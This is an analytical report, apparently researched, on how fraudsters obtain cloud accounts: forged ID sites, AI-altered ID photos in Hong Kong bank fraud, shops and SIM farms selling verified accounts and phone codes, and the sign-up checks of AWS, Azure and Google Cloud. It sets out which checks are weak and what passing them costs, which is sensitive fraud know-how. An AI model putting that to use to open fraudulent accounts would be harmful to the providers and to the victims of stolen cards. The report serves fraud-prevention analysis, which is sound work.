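OnlyFake offered licences for all 50 American states and passports for about 56 other countries, in packs of up to 1,000, according to the US Department of Justice's *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty* from February 2026. Prosecutors said that customers generated at least 10,000 documents between 2021 and 2024, but the true number was probably much higher. At $15 each, 10,000 documents would bring in $150,000, but the site's creator, Nazarenko, agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds. That would be 80,000 documents at full price, and more with bulk discounts. A Manhattan judge decided that the year he had already spent in jail was enough, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website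 Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

American and Dutch authorities seized another marketplace in August 2025. It sold fake licences and other documents for as little as nine dollars, and the FBI linked it to about $6.4 million of illicit proceeds, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents*. At the lowest price, that would be about 700,000 documents. The true number is probably lower, but may still be in the hundreds of thousands. The Dutch police took two physical servers and more than 20 virtual ones. Biometric Update reported that the marketplace soon reappeared at another address.

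Neither announcement mentions cloud accounts. Prosecutors were concerned with banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, which are legally required to identify their customers. But a photograph of a licence that satisfies a bank would presumably satisfy a cloud company that asks for one.

### AI-made faces

Many remote checks also require a selfie or a short video, which the checker compares with the photograph on the document. Someone using a stolen identity card does not match its photograph. Fraudsters in Hong Kong got around this by using AI to blend their own features into the photographs on lost identity cards. In April 2025 the police announced eight arrests and said that 30 of 44 recorded attempts to open bank accounts this way had succeeded, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong banks urged to use government database to combat deepfake applications*.

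That is a success rate of 68%, but it comes from a criminal investigation rather than a controlled test, and the police could count only the attempts they found out about. Banks may have turned away other applicants without reporting them, and other fraudsters may have got through unnoticed, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The figure is also based on checks at a few banks against one group, which may have chosen the banks it found easiest.

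In October 2025 the police arrested 22 more people over the same technique. This group had operated from September 2024 to April 2025, and the police suspected it of laundering more than HK$190 million (about US$24 million), according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos*. The group stopped in the month of the earlier arrests, so the two cases may be connected and should not count as independent evidence of how common the method is.

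An older Hong Kong case suggests that a fraudster who passes an identity check may still be refused credit. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* describes a group that used at least eight stolen identity cards, and face-swapping software for facial checks. By July 2023 the group had opened 54 bank accounts. It also applied for as many as 90 loans, of which lenders granted four. Lenders presumably also checked things like income or credit history. A cloud provider is in a similar position when a new customer asks for a much larger quota, because it is deciding how much credit to extend.

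### What document checks still catch

Automated document checks catch careless forgeries by looking for inconsistencies in the image. A forger has to get many small details right, including the block of coded text at the bottom of a passport. The checks should also be able to catch some forgeries that look perfect on their own. A site that sells a thousand documents in one pack will tend to reuse its templates, backgrounds and portraits, and a provider that compares each new document with earlier ones may notice the repetition. This comparison works better against someone opening hundreds of accounts than against someone who needs only one.

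Comparing an identity document with the issuer's records is a stronger check than examining its image. Francis Fong Po-kiu of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation told the South China Morning Post that banks had no way to verify the faces of all Hong Kong residents, and that a fake card and a fake name could fool an electronic check if they matched each other. With access to the government's database, a bank could have compared the altered photograph with the original. The bank might not have needed that comparison, because people had already reported these cards lost, and an up-to-date list of lost cards would have been enough to refuse them.

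Even a perfect document check would have done little against some of the methods described above. Peach Sandstorm took over accounts whose real owners had already proved they belonged to a university, and a buyer of a verified account benefits from a check that somebody else passed. Ho went through AWS's verification repeatedly, and his failure to pay ended the fraud.

Document checks impose a cost, as GitLab's card rule did. Having to buy a nine-dollar licence would deter a miner using free build minutes, unless he could reuse the document hundreds of times. The price would be negligible to someone in Ho's position, seeking a $5.2 million account.

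## Who sells ready-made cloud accounts, and what do buyers get?

A fraudster who can't pass a provider's checks, or doesn't want to, can buy an account from someone who already has. Shops advertise these accounts on the open web, with prices and customer ratings, and often take orders over messaging apps. Most of what researchers know about this trade concerns social media and email accounts, which they have bought by the thousand and tested. No one seems to have published a similar test of cloud accounts, so the evidence about them is mainly advertisements.

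### What the shops advertise

DomainTools, a company that tracks the registration of internet domain names, has surveyed the shops twice. Its *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* (2025) found over 100 newly registered domains that month whose websites offered verified and aged accounts, but only three sold cloud accounts. The same person or group probably registered all three. A network of 128 nearly identical sites advertised aged Google Ads accounts, and DomainTools suspects that someone built it to push another site up the search rankings. The report lists about 20 domains outside that network, including the three cloud sellers, and most of them sold social media or game accounts.

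Between them, these three shops offered accounts at AWS, Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle, DigitalOcean and Vultr, another company that rents out small servers. They claimed that the accounts were already verified and came with full access. One shop advertised the "Best 32-vCPU & Credit Account" in its site's title. A vCPU is a virtual processor, so an account with a quota of 32 could run 16 two-processor machines at once. The quota lets the buyer start the machines but doesn't cover their cost. Any promotional credit on the account covers it until the credit runs out, and after that the machines run up a bill that may go unpaid.

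DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (August 2026) described a shop that sold AWS accounts for $30, $45 and $70. DomainTools infers from the three prices that the accounts differ in credit or processor quota, but it doesn't report buying any. The shop claimed a rating of 4.9 and more than 2,567 sales, which would have brought in between $77,000 and $180,000 at those prices. But the rating and sales count are advertising, and the shop could have invented them.

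The same survey found shops that sold verified accounts at banks and payment companies. One Vietnamese-language shop offered accounts at dozens of services, including ChatGPT and the AI coding tool Cursor. It took bulk orders and had an interface that let customers' software deal with the shop directly.

A $30 AWS account costs as much as six months of a $5-a-month VPS, so someone who only wants cheap computing and doesn't mind giving his real name would do better to pay a provider. Buying an account makes sense for someone who wants to hide or who plans to run up a bill much larger than the account's price. Whether it makes sense for a miner depends on how efficiently he mines. He would have to use about $1,600 of computing to earn back $30 at the ratio Sysdig found for TeamTNT, which was $53 of computing for each dollar mined. That is far more than the billing thresholds usually allow a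 new customer. He would need only $108 of computing at Charles Parks's ratio of $3.60.

### Why age, history and passed checks raise the price

One shop in the 2026 survey charged $9 for a new Twitter account and $20 for an old one. Old accounts cost more because providers wait for stronger signs of abuse before closing them. A provider has to weigh the harm an account might do against the risk of closing an honest user's account. It can close a day-old account on weak evidence, because an honest user would lose little. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) explains this trade-off. For that study, the researchers bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission.

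Sellers in that study kept accounts in stock for a median of 31 days before selling them, and one seller's accounts had a median age of 323 days. Keeping a stock was fairly safe because Twitter looked mainly for bad behaviour, such as posting spam, and suspended only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant.

An account's age can also make it suspicious. DomainTools advises providers to look for accounts that do nothing for months and then suddenly become very active. But an honest customer may, for example, open an account out of curiosity and start a business a year later, so the pattern is better grounds for a further check than for closing the account.

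A cloud account's payment history is probably worth more than its age alone, because it can raise the account's limits. An account that has sat unused for a year has no such history, so a buyer who pays extra for its age may still get a new customer's quota. Sellers can age an account just by waiting, but to offer one with paid invoices they must have spent money or stolen the account from someone who did.

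An account also costs more for each check it has passed. In 2013, Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without one. Facebook accounts cost about 10 cents each without a phone check and between 45 cents and $1.50 with one. The researchers took the Facebook prices from advertisements and did not test the accounts, so some offers may have been scams.

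An audience adds far more to an account's price than any of these checks. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) covers 38,253 offers collected from 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024, with a median asking price of $157. The offers totaled more than $64 million, or about $1,700 each on average, so a minority of very expensive accounts made up most of the total. These are asking prices, and the study doesn't show how many accounts sold.

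### Who supplies the shops

Some shops sell accounts from account farmers, who use software to open them in bulk and often leave them to age. Others resell one another's stock. Thomas and colleagues noticed that accounts from several sellers of Twitter accounts followed the same naming patterns, which changed at about the same time. The sellers either used the same software or had the same supplier. One seller's accounts matched the patterns of nine others. Counting shops therefore overstates the number of people producing accounts, as it would with the three cloud shops of December 2024.

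Farmers buy much of what they need from other specialists. The largest Twitter sellers each had well over 10,000 internet addresses available on a given day, probably on hacked computers, so that their sign-ups didn't all seem to come from one place. They also used services that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out. To confirm the Twitter accounts, sellers used fraudulent email accounts. They confirmed 60% of the accounts in the study with Hotmail addresses, at a time when a Hotmail account cost between 0.4 and 3 cents. DomainTools says fraudulent email accounts are still used to open other accounts, because nearly every service, including cloud hosting, asks for an email address at sign-up.

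Phone numbers come from SIM farms, which keep thousands of SIM cards connected so customers can receive codes on them. In October 2025 European police closed a network that had supported more than 49 million fake accounts, according to ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* (2025). They seized 40,000 active cards in 1,200 SIM boxes, which are devices that each hold many cards. That is more than 1,200 accounts per active card, although the network had probably used and discarded many other cards by then.

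CyberScoop reported that the network supplied numbers to people in more than 80 countries. Europol said these people used the numbers to set up accounts on social media and communications platforms. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) links the group to frauds against more than 3,000 victims. None of these reports mentions cloud accounts.

Some accounts for sale are stolen. DomainTools calls the sale of old Reddit accounts with high reputation scores "near-certain evidence" of theft, because a good score takes years of real participation. That seems too strong, since some owners sell their own accounts and account farmers can build up a score over time. Still, stealing is the quickest way to get an account with a long history, and the same would be true of a cloud account with years of paid invoices.

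Farmed and stolen accounts both become easier to detect when they change hands. The new user logs in from a different place and device, and may immediately change the recovery address. DomainTools recommends that providers require further proof of identity when they see this combination.

The shops handle the marketing, payment and customer service. Some suppliers sell hosting instead of accounts. One was FUNNULL, a company that served investment scams.

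### What a phone code costs

Phone verification is the best-measured part of the trade. Many services text new users a code to check that they have a phone number. For a fee, vendors let customers receive the code on a number from a SIM farm. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at Cambridge, introduced a daily index of these vendors' prices across 197 countries and more than 500 online platforms.

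The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the price of receiving one code, although press coverage often calls this the price of a fake account. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic, and chose from the ten largest a few that published both their prices and the number of codes they had available. A program collects these figures, and the index averages the prices, giving more weight to offers with more stock. The index relies on the vendors' own statements about stock and leaves out vendors that show their prices only to registered customers.

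In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Average prices also varied by platform, from 8 cents for Meta and Shopify to 12 cents for Amazon, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

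Demand can also raise prices. The researchers examined the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that the price of a code rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence campaigns drove the increases. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign aimed at one country's voters needs numbers from that country, whereas it can use Facebook accounts from anywhere. The price pattern fits this explanation well, but the researchers did not observe who was buying.

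Some codes are cheap because they often don't work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Many platforms now recognise and refuse virtual numbers, which businesses can rent in bulk online, but they have much more trouble telling a physical SIM card in a farm from an ordinary customer's. If a vendor charged 26 cents whether or not the code worked, a 21% success rate would raise the price of each working code to about $1.24.

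The index covers AWS, so there is evidently some demand for codes to open AWS accounts. Dek explains that a vendor can use one SIM card at hundreds of platforms. The vendor recovers the cost of the card from popular platforms such as Facebook and Telegram, and most of what it earns from the rest is profit. A code for a cloud company can therefore be cheap even if few people want one.

The phone check accounts for very little of the price of a ready-made AWS account. A verification code for an American phone number costs, on average, less than 1% of a $30 account price. A stolen card at the Brazilian shop described earlier cost up to $4, and forged documents cost between $9 and $15. The rest presumably covers failed sign-ups, labor, waiting time, any credit on the account and the seller's profit. Much higher code prices would barely change the price of a cloud account, but they could ruin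 someone who sells social media accounts for a few cents.

Governments can affect the supply of phone numbers. Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers. Vendors, including some inside Russia, still sold numbers from other countries. In April 2025 Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, and the Cambridge team proposes using the index to measure the law's effect.

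### Storm-1152 and the 750 million accounts

The largest documented account seller is a group in Vietnam that Microsoft calls Storm-1152. By December 2023 it had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime*. These were user accounts of the kind used for Outlook or Hotmail email, and they came without Azure subscriptions or servers. Cahill (2024), the law firm that represented Microsoft, describes them as email accounts. A buyer who wanted a server would still have had to open an Azure subscription and pass its payment checks, or use the address to sign up elsewhere.

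Microsoft says the group earned millions of dollars. If it had earned $10 million and sold every account, the average price would have been 1.3 cents, within the range that Hotmail accounts sold for in 2013.

Storm-1152 sold the accounts openly through the website Hotmailbox.me. It also ran services that defeated CAPTCHAs, with instructional videos and customer support. The buyers included Octo Tempest, also known as Scattered Spider, a group that breaks into large companies and extorts money from them. Microsoft says criminals need a great many accounts because companies close fraudulent ones quickly, and that they buy them because making them all would take time away from their crimes.

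The accounts were also useful for abusing free trials. According to Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud*, in March 2023 many fraudulent Outlook and Hotmail users signed up for trials at one of Microsoft's large customers and caused outages. The customer then blocked all new sign-ups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses, which must have turned away many honest people.

Microsoft's *Complaint*, filed in a federal court in New York, names Duong Dinh Tu, Linh Van Nguyen and Tai Van Nguyen as defendants. On 7 December 2023 the court let Microsoft seize the group's American infrastructure and take its websites offline. Sign-ups for Microsoft accounts fell by about 60%, which closely matches the share that Microsoft later judged abusive, so most attempts to open an account before the seizure were probably fraudulent.

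The group began to rebuild in late January 2024, about seven weeks after the court order, according to Arkose Labs, the security company that supplied Microsoft's sign-up puzzles. It first made its sites accessible only from within Vietnam, then launched a new CAPTCHA service, RockCAPTCHA, and tried to recruit AI engineers, including doctoral students and professors. Microsoft seized RockCAPTCHA's site too in July 2024, as reported in CyberScoop's *Microsoft seizes domain used by Vietnamese group to sell fake accounts, services*.

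Microsoft also referred the case to American law enforcement, but its later account of the case mentions no arrests. The *Proposed Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction* shows that Microsoft later sought a default judgment, which a court can grant when defendants don't answer a lawsuit. Microsoft's lead lawyer on the case said the group's activity had dropped to almost nothing "for quite some time" after the first lawsuit. It is not known whether the same people now sell accounts under another name.

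### What earlier crackdowns did to price and supply

Academic studies from a decade earlier tracked what happened after two crackdowns on account sellers. In the first, Twitter used patterns Thomas and colleagues had found to suspend an estimated 95% of the fraudulent accounts registered by the 27 sellers in their study, including accounts still in stock. The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more accounts from ten of the sellers, and 90% were already suspended when they arrived. One seller said that "all of the stock got suspended", as had everyone else's. Two weeks later, when prices had not risen noticeably, the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and only 54% were suspended on arrival.

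The suspension destroyed the sellers' stock but did not make new accounts much harder to open, so the sellers opened more. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommended making registration more expensive and detecting fraudulent accounts at sign-up, before anyone misuses them.

Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy bought 4,695 Google accounts that had passed a phone check for their 2014 study, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*. During the study, the market price fell by 30–40% because sellers had found free internet phone services that supplied new numbers at almost no cost. In January, Google blocked some of these numbers and limited how many accounts the others could verify. The price then returned to its earlier level, according to *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a presentation of the same study by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues.

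By April, the carrier behind 80% of the accounts in the earlier purchases was behind only 12%, and some sellers had switched to internet phone services that the researchers had not seen before. Google had not stopped the trade, but it had pushed prices back up to their level before the loophole.

The researchers suggest that providers watch these prices as an early warning, since a sudden fall may mean sellers have found a way around a check. A cloud company could do the same, but it would need prices collected over months or years. One shop's prices in August 2026 can't show whether AWS accounts are becoming easier or harder to get.

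NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, similarly found that manipulating social media was surprisingly cheap and easy, even though it heard anecdotal evidence that prices had risen after the platforms promised to protect themselves better.

### What a buyer may actually receive

People who buy accounts from criminals can't complain to a court or, in most cases, to the provider. Eight of the Twitter sellers tried to deliver a total of 3,317 duplicates, and one tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times. Someone also logged in to 10% of the purchased accounts after the sale, typically within three days, and 6% later showed activity suggesting the seller had resold them. The researchers had deliberately left the passwords unchanged, which made this easier. But changing the password doesn't protect a buyer if the seller still controls the account's email address,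 and fewer than half of the Twitter accounts came with access to that address.

A cloud buyer faces a similar risk with the phone number. In the Google study, the numbers typically remained in use for less than an hour, compared with a month for honest users. If the provider later asks for a second code, the buyer may be unable to receive it. A provider can therefore cause trouble for buyers by repeating the phone check, with little inconvenience to honest customers who still have their phones.

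Some sellers offer guarantees. In 2013, sellers of Twitter accounts promised 48 hours of support, during which customers could request replacements for accounts that didn't work, and some honoured this when researchers reported duplicates. Such a guarantee covers an account that doesn't work when delivered, but not one that the provider closes in the second week. It is also of little use after a mass suspension, when the seller has no replacements left to send. A cloud buyer would need a longer guarantee than a spammer who buys a four-cent Twitter account, because the cloud buyer has paid far more and loses his servers along with the account.

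The number of working cloud accounts sold is unknown, and so is how long they last. Survival rates for other kinds of accounts vary too much to support an estimate of their lifespan. Within a month, Google had disabled 68% of the phone-verified accounts from the first purchases. Twitter suspended only 8% of the dormant accounts in its study. Cloud accounts might not last as long as either kind, because their users run up bills, or they might last longer, because providers have a reason to leave paying accounts alone.

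Outside researchers also have less to observe with cloud accounts than with social media accounts. Beluri and colleagues could look up more than 11,000 of the social media accounts on offer because the sellers linked to public profiles. A cloud account has no public profile, so a researcher can't tell whether it exists without buying it. Thomas and colleagues limited their study to Twitter because no other company they asked gave them permission. Cloud providers could count the bought accounts they detect and measure how long each one lasted, but they would miss any they didn't detect.

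## What do AWS, Azure and Google Cloud check at sign-up?

A shop can charge $30 for an AWS account partly because it has already passed AWS's sign-up checks. A new customer at one of the three large clouds may have to confirm an email address or an existing login, solve a puzzle, enter a phone code and supply a card. The provider may also score the sign-up for risk without telling the customer, and ask for more proof if something looks wrong. Each check establishes something narrow, and none of the three providers applies them all to every customer.

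### Email addresses and existing logins

Azure accepts a Microsoft or GitHub account, according to Microsoft's page on opening an Azure account. Google Cloud uses a Google account. AWS traditionally asked for an email address and a new password, but its newer sign-up accepts a Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login.

Confirming an email address shows that the applicant can open the inbox, but it is weak evidence of anything else. Fraudulent email accounts can cost less than a cent, and a thief who has hijacked somebody's account passes the check as easily as its owner.

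An existing login can also help the provider recognise a customer it already has. When a person first signs in to a Microsoft product with GitHub, GitHub shares the name and email addresses on the account, including private addresses, and Microsoft checks whether they match an existing customer. AWS's new sign-up creates a personal profile called a Builder ID, and AWS allows only one per email address. These rules make it harder to get a second trial with the same address, but they don't stop a person who has several addresses.

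### Puzzles and phone codes

The three companies don't list a puzzle in their descriptions of their trials, but a customer may still meet one, for example when creating the Microsoft account that Azure asks for. A puzzle is meant to show that a person is filling in the form, but it only adds a small cost to each automated sign-up, as PurpleUrchin and Storm-1152 showed. It hardly hinders someone who fills in the form by hand, which is all that a fraudster like Ho Jun Jia needed to do.

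Azure requires a phone number. AWS's older sign-up also sent a code by text or voice call, according to W3Schools' *AWS Cloud Get Started*, but the steps AWS lists for its new sign-up don't include a phone check. Google Cloud's trial terms don't mention a phone check either, although Google may ask for a number when someone creates the underlying Google account.

A correct code shows that the applicant could receive a message at that number at the time. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot issues when you sign up for a new account* says that Azure won't accept internet phone numbers, which excludes some of the cheapest numbers but not those from SIM farms. It also says that customers can use any number that meets the requirements, and that Microsoft doesn't store it as the account's contact number. The check therefore links the account to a phone without showing that the phone belongs to the person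 named on the account.

Phone numbers are more useful for spotting repetition. A provider can link 20 applications that use the same number, but a single fraudulent application with its own number looks like any other.

### Cards and temporary holds

Azure and Google Cloud require a payment method even for a free trial. Azure accepts credit cards and non-prepaid debit cards. Google Cloud accepts cards and other payment methods, and may also require customers in some countries to verify a bank account. Both companies may place a temporary hold of up to a dollar on the card.

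The hold shows that the card works. Azure also requires the name, address and security code to match the card, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot a declined card*. Many stolen records lack one of these details and are useless here, but a thief with the complete record can still pass. The cardholder might notice a pending transaction from Google, but it will disappear without any money leaving the account.

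Azure refuses prepaid and virtual cards, probably because people can often buy prepaid cards without proving their identity and because such a card may not hold enough to pay the eventual bill. The rule also shuts out honest customers who have no other card. Azure doesn't accept debit cards in Hong Kong or Brazil.

Microsoft says it uses the phone number and card to "validate that account holders are real people and not bots". A card suggests that a real bank customer exists, but someone else may be opening the account, and even the cardholder can fail to pay the bill.

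### Hidden risk scores

Online businesses commonly score new customers by combining many weak signals about the device, the network connection and the payment details. The device may have opened other accounts, or the card may come from a different country than the other details on the application. An honest customer who is travelling can trigger the same signals, so no single one proves much, but several together may justify a refusal or a further check.

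The three cloud companies publish very little about how they screen new customers, presumably because fraudsters would read it too. The clearest signs are in how they treat different customers. AWS asks only some new customers for a card, so it must have a way of deciding which ones. Google Cloud warns that it may limit access to products during the trial to prevent abuse.

The scoring sometimes blocks customers without explanation. In *azure subscription*, Mazumdar (2025) asked for help on Microsoft's forum after Azure wouldn't validate a phone number. The reply suggested telling the billing team that the number "did not pass security checks", so that the team could add it to a list of approved numbers. Azure evidently assesses the number itself as well as whether the customer can read the code, and support staff can overrule that assessment. The forum reply doesn't show what the assessment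 is based on.

Scoring works best against people who open accounts in bulk, because accounts opened with the same software, as PurpleUrchin's were, tend to have features in common. A careful fraudster who opens one account gives the provider much less to compare, and Ho's application as Marc Merrill probably looked more legitimate than most honest ones.

A person who buys an account avoids the sign-up score altogether, since the seller has already faced it.

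### Extra proof, or a worse offer

A provider that doubts an applicant can ask for more evidence. AWS says it occasionally requests additional information during sign-up, such as a payment method, and holds $1 for three to five days to verify the account. Microsoft's *Azure free account terms & conditions* also let the company ask customers how they are using Azure and require them to provide "reasonable documentation" on request. The terms ban mining, spamming and denial-of-service attacks, so Microsoft may ask a customer to explain unusually heavy use of a machine.

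Requests for documents didn't stop Ho. Providers might catch a mining operation that has no cover story by asking what the machines are for, but Charles Parks had a cover story ready.

The provider can also accept the customer but withhold the free credit. AWS puts people who don't qualify for its free plan on the paid plan and requires payment details. Honest customers may be affected too. In *New Azure account created but $200 Free Trial credit not received*, Nguyen (2026) reported opening an Azure account for the first time and getting a pay-as-you-go subscription with no credit. On AWS's forum, another user complained that AWS had called a brand-new account an old one and refused the free plan. The providers may have made a mistake or confused these users with someone else, or the users may have forgotten an earlier account. Forum complaints don't show how often this happens.

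### The three trials compared

The table shows the terms for new customers, taken from AWS's FAQ and its description of the new sign-up, Microsoft's account page, and Google Cloud's trial documentation.

| | AWS (new sign-up) | Azure free account | Google Cloud Free Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon, plus an emailed code | Microsoft or GitHub | Google |
| Phone number | Not among the listed steps | Required | Not among the listed requirements |
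| Payment method | None for most new customers, but AWS may ask for one | Credit card or non-prepaid debit card | Card or other method; in some countries also a bank account check |
| Temporary hold | $1, if AWS asks for a card | Possibly $1 | $0 to $1 |
| Credit | $100, and up to $100 more for trying out services | $200 | $300 |
| Time limit | 6 months | 30 days | 90 days |
| Who is ineligible | Anyone who has, or has had, an AWS account | Anyone who has already had the offer | Anyone who has had the trial, or has paid for Google Cloud, Google Maps Platform or Firebase |
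| What happens at the end | AWS suspends the account, and erases it 90 days later | Microsoft disables the account and its services | Google closes the trial billing account and stops its resources |

In each case the customer can continue by upgrading to a paid account. Azure also includes 750 hours a month of certain small virtual machines for the first 12 months, enough to run one continuously, but customers must move to pay-as-you-go after the first 30 days to keep this.

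Google offers the most credit, but the time limit may matter more to someone who wants one cheap server. A server that costs $5 a month would use only $5 of Azure's credit before the trial ended, $15 of Google's and $30 of AWS's. The amount of credit matters more to someone who wants to run many machines at once. Quotas limit how many they can run, and Azure won't raise its quotas until the customer upgrades.

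All three companies limit the trial to new customers, which works only if they can recognise old ones. A phone number or card is useful at sign-up in large part because it can show that the applicant has signed up before, even though it may reveal little about who they are.

### AWS drops the card

AWS has changed its terms for new customers twice in a year and a half. Accounts opened before 15 July 2025 came with 12 months of limited free use, and AWS charged its standard rates for anything beyond the limits. In principle, someone could have used the "play and run" tactic under these terms, as PurpleUrchin did elsewhere.

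On 16 July 2025, AWS (2025) announced a credit system for new customers. They get $100 when they sign up and can earn another $100 by using services such as EC2, which rents out servers. According to InfoQ's *AWS Introduces New Risk-Free Account Plan with Enhanced Free Credits*, the extra credit comes in steps of $20 for exploratory tasks, such as starting a server and shutting it down. Customers can choose a free plan that ends after six months or when the credits run out, whichever comes first. AWS charges them nothing unless they upgrade.

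AWS launched a new sign-up in October 2026 and is introducing it gradually. The customer chooses a Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login, gives a name, enters an emailed code, sets a password and fills in contact details. Most new customers don't need a card. A coding agent can also open such an account for its user, as *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026) describes.

AWS's free plan is enough to get a disposable server. It includes EC2, and $100 of credit would cover three $5-a-month servers for the full six months. The plan is of little use to someone who wants to run a large AI model, because it excludes Capacity Blocks, which reserve powerful machines for AI work, and services that would use up the whole credit at once.

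AWS doesn't seem to have explained publicly how it expects the change to affect fraud, but its terms suggest that it now relies more on other companies' sign-up checks. An Amazon account with ten years of purchases is fairly good evidence of a real customer, but a GitHub account may be no evidence at all, since PurpleUrchin opened thousands of them. AWS doesn't say whether it considers the outside account's age or history. If it ignores them, its new sign-up is about as strong as the weakest of the four logins, plus whatever its hidden scoring adds.

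AWS also has less information for recognizing returning customers. Someone who comes back with a new login may leave no card or phone number to compare with the old account, in which case AWS has to enforce its rule against repeat trials using the email address, the contact details and hidden signals such as the device. Without a card there can also be no chargeback, which is one of the ways AWS learns about fraud afterwards.

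AWS can lose at most $200 of computing on a free-plan account at list prices, and less at its own cost. PurpleUrchin's unpaid bills could reach about that much, but a fraud on the scale of Ho's can't happen on the free plan. The cap applies to each account, so a thousand fraudulent accounts could still use $100,000 of credit without earning any extra credit. The cap also doesn't limit the harm their servers do to other people, since a server that sends scam emails for six months may cost AWS only $30.

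For miners, not needing a card may matter more than the cap. At the ratio Sysdig found for TeamTNT, $100 of computing mines about $1.90 of cryptocurrency. That is less than the $4 price of a stolen card but more than the few cents an email account costs. AWS can prevent this by asking for a card when a sign-up looks suspicious, but its success depends on how accurately it scores sign-ups.

According to AWS's security blog, people can sign in with Google or another outside login only if they created their AWS account that way. So a thief who steals the Google password of someone who joined AWS before these logins were introduced can't simply use it to enter that person's AWS account. If the customer joined through Google, a stolen Google login may also give the thief access to AWS.

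A student without a credit card can now try AWS, and nobody on the free plan can get a surprise bill. Customers who upgrade can set a monthly spending limit, starting at $20, and AWS pauses their machines when they reach it. The limit would also reduce the damage if someone stole their access keys.

### Counts of blocked sign-ups

Microsoft says it blocked about 1.6 million bot sign-up attempts an hour between April 2024 and April 2025. The figure covers Microsoft's services in general, including free email, so most of the attempts probably had nothing to do with cloud servers. AWS and Google Cloud don't seem to publish a comparable count.

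Practical 365, summarising Microsoft's 2025 annual security report, reports 15.9 billion requests to open accounts from January to June 2025, over 90% of them made by bots. That would be about 14.3 billion bot requests, or 3.3 million an hour, which is about twice Microsoft's hourly count of 1.6 million. Spread over a whole year, the same requests would match Microsoft's count, so the 15.9 billion may cover 12 months. If it does cover six, either the bots became much more active or the two figures count different things.

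You can't tell from a count of blocked attempts how many got through. If Microsoft blocked 14 billion attempts and that was 98% of the total, about 286 million fake accounts were created. If it was 99.9%, the figure was about 14 million. Storm-1152 created 750 million accounts, equal to only 20 days of blocked attempts, but these mattered more because customers could buy and use them.

We also can't tell from the count how many people were behind the attempts. A program that fails may try again thousands of times, so a handful of operators could account for a large share. The number can rise because there are more attackers, because the same attackers fail more often and retry, or because Microsoft mistakenly blocks more honest people. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes the same 1.6 million as "bot-driven or fake account sign-ups", which is broader because it can include fake accounts opened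 by hand.

A provider could publish more useful figures by investigating a random sample of the accounts it accepted months later and reporting what share were fraudulent. It could also accept a small random sample of the applications it would normally refuse, put tight limits on what those accounts could run, and see how many belonged to honest customers.

### Missed fraud and refused customers

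Without such figures, we can still illustrate the choice providers face with invented numbers. Suppose a provider gets 100,000 sign-ups, of which 5,000 are fraudulent and 95,000 are honest. A check that catches 90% of the fraudulent sign-ups and wrongly stops 2% of the honest ones lets 500 fraudulent accounts through and refuses 1,900 honest customers. A stricter check that catches 98% and wrongly stops 10% lets only 100 fraudulent accounts through but refuses 9,500 honest customers.

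Moving from the first check to the second, stricter one stops 400 more fraudsters and 7,600 more honest customers, or 19 honest customers for each extra fraudster. About two-thirds of everyone the stricter check stops are honest.

Whether the stricter check is worthwhile depends on how much fraudulent accounts cost the provider and how much the refused honest customers would have been worth. If a fraudulent account costs the provider $200, the stricter check saves $80,000, or $10.53 for each additional honest customer it refuses. Few cloud companies would turn away a genuine customer to save $10.53, since some customers will go on to spend thousands. If one of those 400 fraudsters was another Parks, whose account would have cost $500,000, the saving rises to about $76 per refused customer. The decision can therefore depend on a few very large frauds, which are the hardest to estimate.

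Whether the stricter check makes sense for a company depends even more on how common fraud is among its sign-ups. If half of all sign-ups were fraudulent, as some hosts told Spamhaus in 2012, the stricter check would turn away another 4,000 fraudsters and another 4,000 honest customers per 100,000 sign-ups. That is one honest customer for each fraudster, instead of 19.

The calculation also treats each sign-up as a different person, but a fraudster who fails can try again. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, he needs ten attempts on average to get an account, and with the stricter check he needs 50. If each attempt uses up a $4 stolen card, an account costs him $40 in cards under the first check and $200 under the second, which is as much as Azure's trial credit. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, though. A provider that has recognised a fraudster's device may refuse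 all his later attempts, and a fraudster who has found a gap may keep getting through until the provider closes it.

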